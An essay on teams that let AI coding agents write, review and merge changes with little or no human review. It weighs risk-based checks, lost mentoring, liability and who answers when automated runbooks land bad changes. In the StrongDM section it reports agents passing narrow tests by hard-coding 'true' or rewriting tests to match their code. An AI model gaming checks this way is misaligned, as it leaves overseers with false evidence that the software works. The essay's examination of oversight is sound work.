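Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. He suggests asking for different kinds of evidence depending on the risk. A correction to the documentation needs very little, while a dangerous change might need tests written by a person, a security scan, the code owner's review and a trial release to a few users. These checks are less likely to fail together than two models reading the same code.

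### Knowledge, costs and legal duties

Monperrus thinks agents can spread knowledge better than busy colleagues do, by writing an explanation whenever a change merges. An accurate explanation would have helped Chidi at 3 a.m. But a team doesn't learn from explanations nobody reads, and a review at least requires one person to look at the change. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it.

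Much of that conversation may be disappearing anyway. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Among those asked to compare code review now with review before AI-assisted coding, 62% agreed that it felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee described no longer feeling like a teacher, but like a messenger passing comments back to a language model.

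People at that company still review code, so keeping human approval doesn't by itself preserve the teaching. Among respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, and 38% disagreed. Another interviewee didn't want to automate reviewing completely, because it was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. Adams and colleagues think Meta loses little knowledge for now, since RADAR handles changes unlike those that people usually review, but they expect this to become less true as RADAR takes on more changes.

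Monperrus notes that developers in large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. He gives no comparable figure for what review prevents, so his claim that review is no longer worth the time is a judgement. That claim is plausible for a corrected spelling mistake but hard to believe for the payment key. His argument therefore supports sorting changes by risk better than it supports dropping review in general.

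Monperrus makes an exception for changes that legally need a named approver. Newman and colleagues note that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, and Debian, a version of Linux, go further and require human review of every pull request. Developers seem to want a similar limit. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports that they would like a risk-scoring tool, provided it never makes the final decision to ship or to accept a risk.

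Even where no rule requires a reviewer, not having one may matter in a dispute. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks who would be liable if unreviewed code failed in a security product: the engineers who designed the process, the supplier of the model or the company that sold the software. It also points out that sellers still use the disclaimers they wrote when people read the code. A customer who asks how a product was made could get an honest answer and still be unable to tell whether the process was good enough.

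### Teams that don't require human review

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a team of three engineers, later seven, who spent five months building a product in which Codex wrote every line. The agents produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own work, asked other agents to review it, and revised it until they approved it. It then often merged the change itself.

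The engineers focused on rules that software could enforce. They set the order in which parts of the program could depend on each other, and had automated checks reject anything that broke it. When an agent failed, they asked what information or tool it had lacked. This is a form of responsibility for the whole process, and it seems to have taken a lot of work.

At first, the agents copied whatever patterns they found, good or bad, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up the code. Later the team wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations. Most of the resulting corrections take under a minute to review. Lopopolo admits that nobody knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

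The team merges quickly because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That was plausible for a test version used by hundreds of OpenAI's own staff and some outside testers. At Ana's shop, a correction meant finding and refunding every customer who had paid twice. Lopopolo says that so few barriers to merging would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code, but the harm a mistake could do seems a better guide to how many barriers a team needs than the amount of code it produces.

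StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems, went further and banned human review. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), sets out the rules for what he calls a software factory in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The rules also forbid people to write the code.

His team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or could rewrite the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user would try to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. The team measures the share of attempts at these scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, and a language model does much of the judging.

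Agents built imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs to run the scenarios against. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way and try failures that would be dangerous on the real services. The same method could have protected Ana's shop. An imitation bank could have taken the money and then lost the confirmation, repeatedly, until somebody noticed the double charge. But a person would first have had to think of that scenario or let the agents explore widely enough to find it.

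Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it had three members and was three months old, and described it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). He was impressed by the imitation services but wrote that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. He also doubted the economics, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on running models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

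Stanford Law School adds that the models that write StrongDM's code may share blind spots with the models that judge it, no matter how many scenarios they run. McCarthy gives no figures for bugs or incidents, and neither does Lopopolo, whose employer sells Codex. Their accounts are good evidence that a small, expert team can build working software this way when it starts from scratch. The shop, however, would have to start with an existing payment service, and nobody has turned that service's unwritten rules into scenarios.

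### Who answers when the rules pass a bad change

Suppose the function that the runbook deleted was still in use. The program that prints return labels looked it up by name, so a search for ordinary calls missed it, and the next morning customers can't return anything. No person approved the deletion, but at least three people could be asked to explain it: whoever set the risk threshold, whoever owns the runbook and whoever owns the returns service.

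The owner of the threshold can't easily explain a single bad change, because any threshold above zero will let some through, and the change at the 34th percentile of risk may have been a reasonable bet. They should instead answer for the overall rate of bad changes, which they can do only if they stated beforehand how many incidents they expected. Otherwise they can describe any result as acceptable. They should also have to show what happened to the changes that a stricter threshold would have stopped.

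The runbook's owner knows, or should know, how it identifies dead code. They could have told the agent to search for names as well as calls, and they can stop the runbook before it deletes anything else. They have the most to explain about this fault. They are also the closest match here to the batch owner that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend.

Checking the results is harder than understanding the instructions. If a runbook lands 2,000 changes a day and 1% are faulty, it adds 20 faults a day. An owner who reads 20 changes chosen at random has only an 18% chance of seeing a faulty one. Reading 300 would raise the chance to 95%, but would use up most of the time automation was supposed to save. While a runbook is new, a low daily limit on changes protects the company better than random checks, because it limits the damage before anyone notices a problem.

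The owner of the returns service didn't ask for the change and may not have known about it. It would be unfair to blame them for the deletion, but they can answer for whether a test covered return labels and how quickly the team restored the function. If they are to answer for those things, they need the power to keep runbooks out of their code. Without it, they would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a rule that somebody else chose.

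Meta's delay before landing gives people time to reject a change, which may protect service owners. But unless someone is assigned to check changes during the delay, people may each leave the check to someone else, as they can when a review request goes to a whole team.

Three owners can also blame one another. The threshold's owner can say the runbook was faulty, the runbook's owner can say the score allowed the change, and both can say the service lacked a test. A company could prevent much of this by making the runbook's owner the first to answer for any change the runbook produces, and by recording that person's name on the change. Where there is no runbook, as when Cursor's approval feature passes a change below a risk limit, the requester could be the first to answer for the change, and whoever set the limit could answer for the pattern across many changes.

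Adams and colleagues write that a runbook that causes an incident loses its clean record, and that Meta may block it permanently. They don't say who has to explain the incident, or to whom. Blocking a runbook is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because a runbook can't explain what it did. That explanation could come from the engineer who wrote its instructions or the manager who decided that people no longer needed to read its changes.
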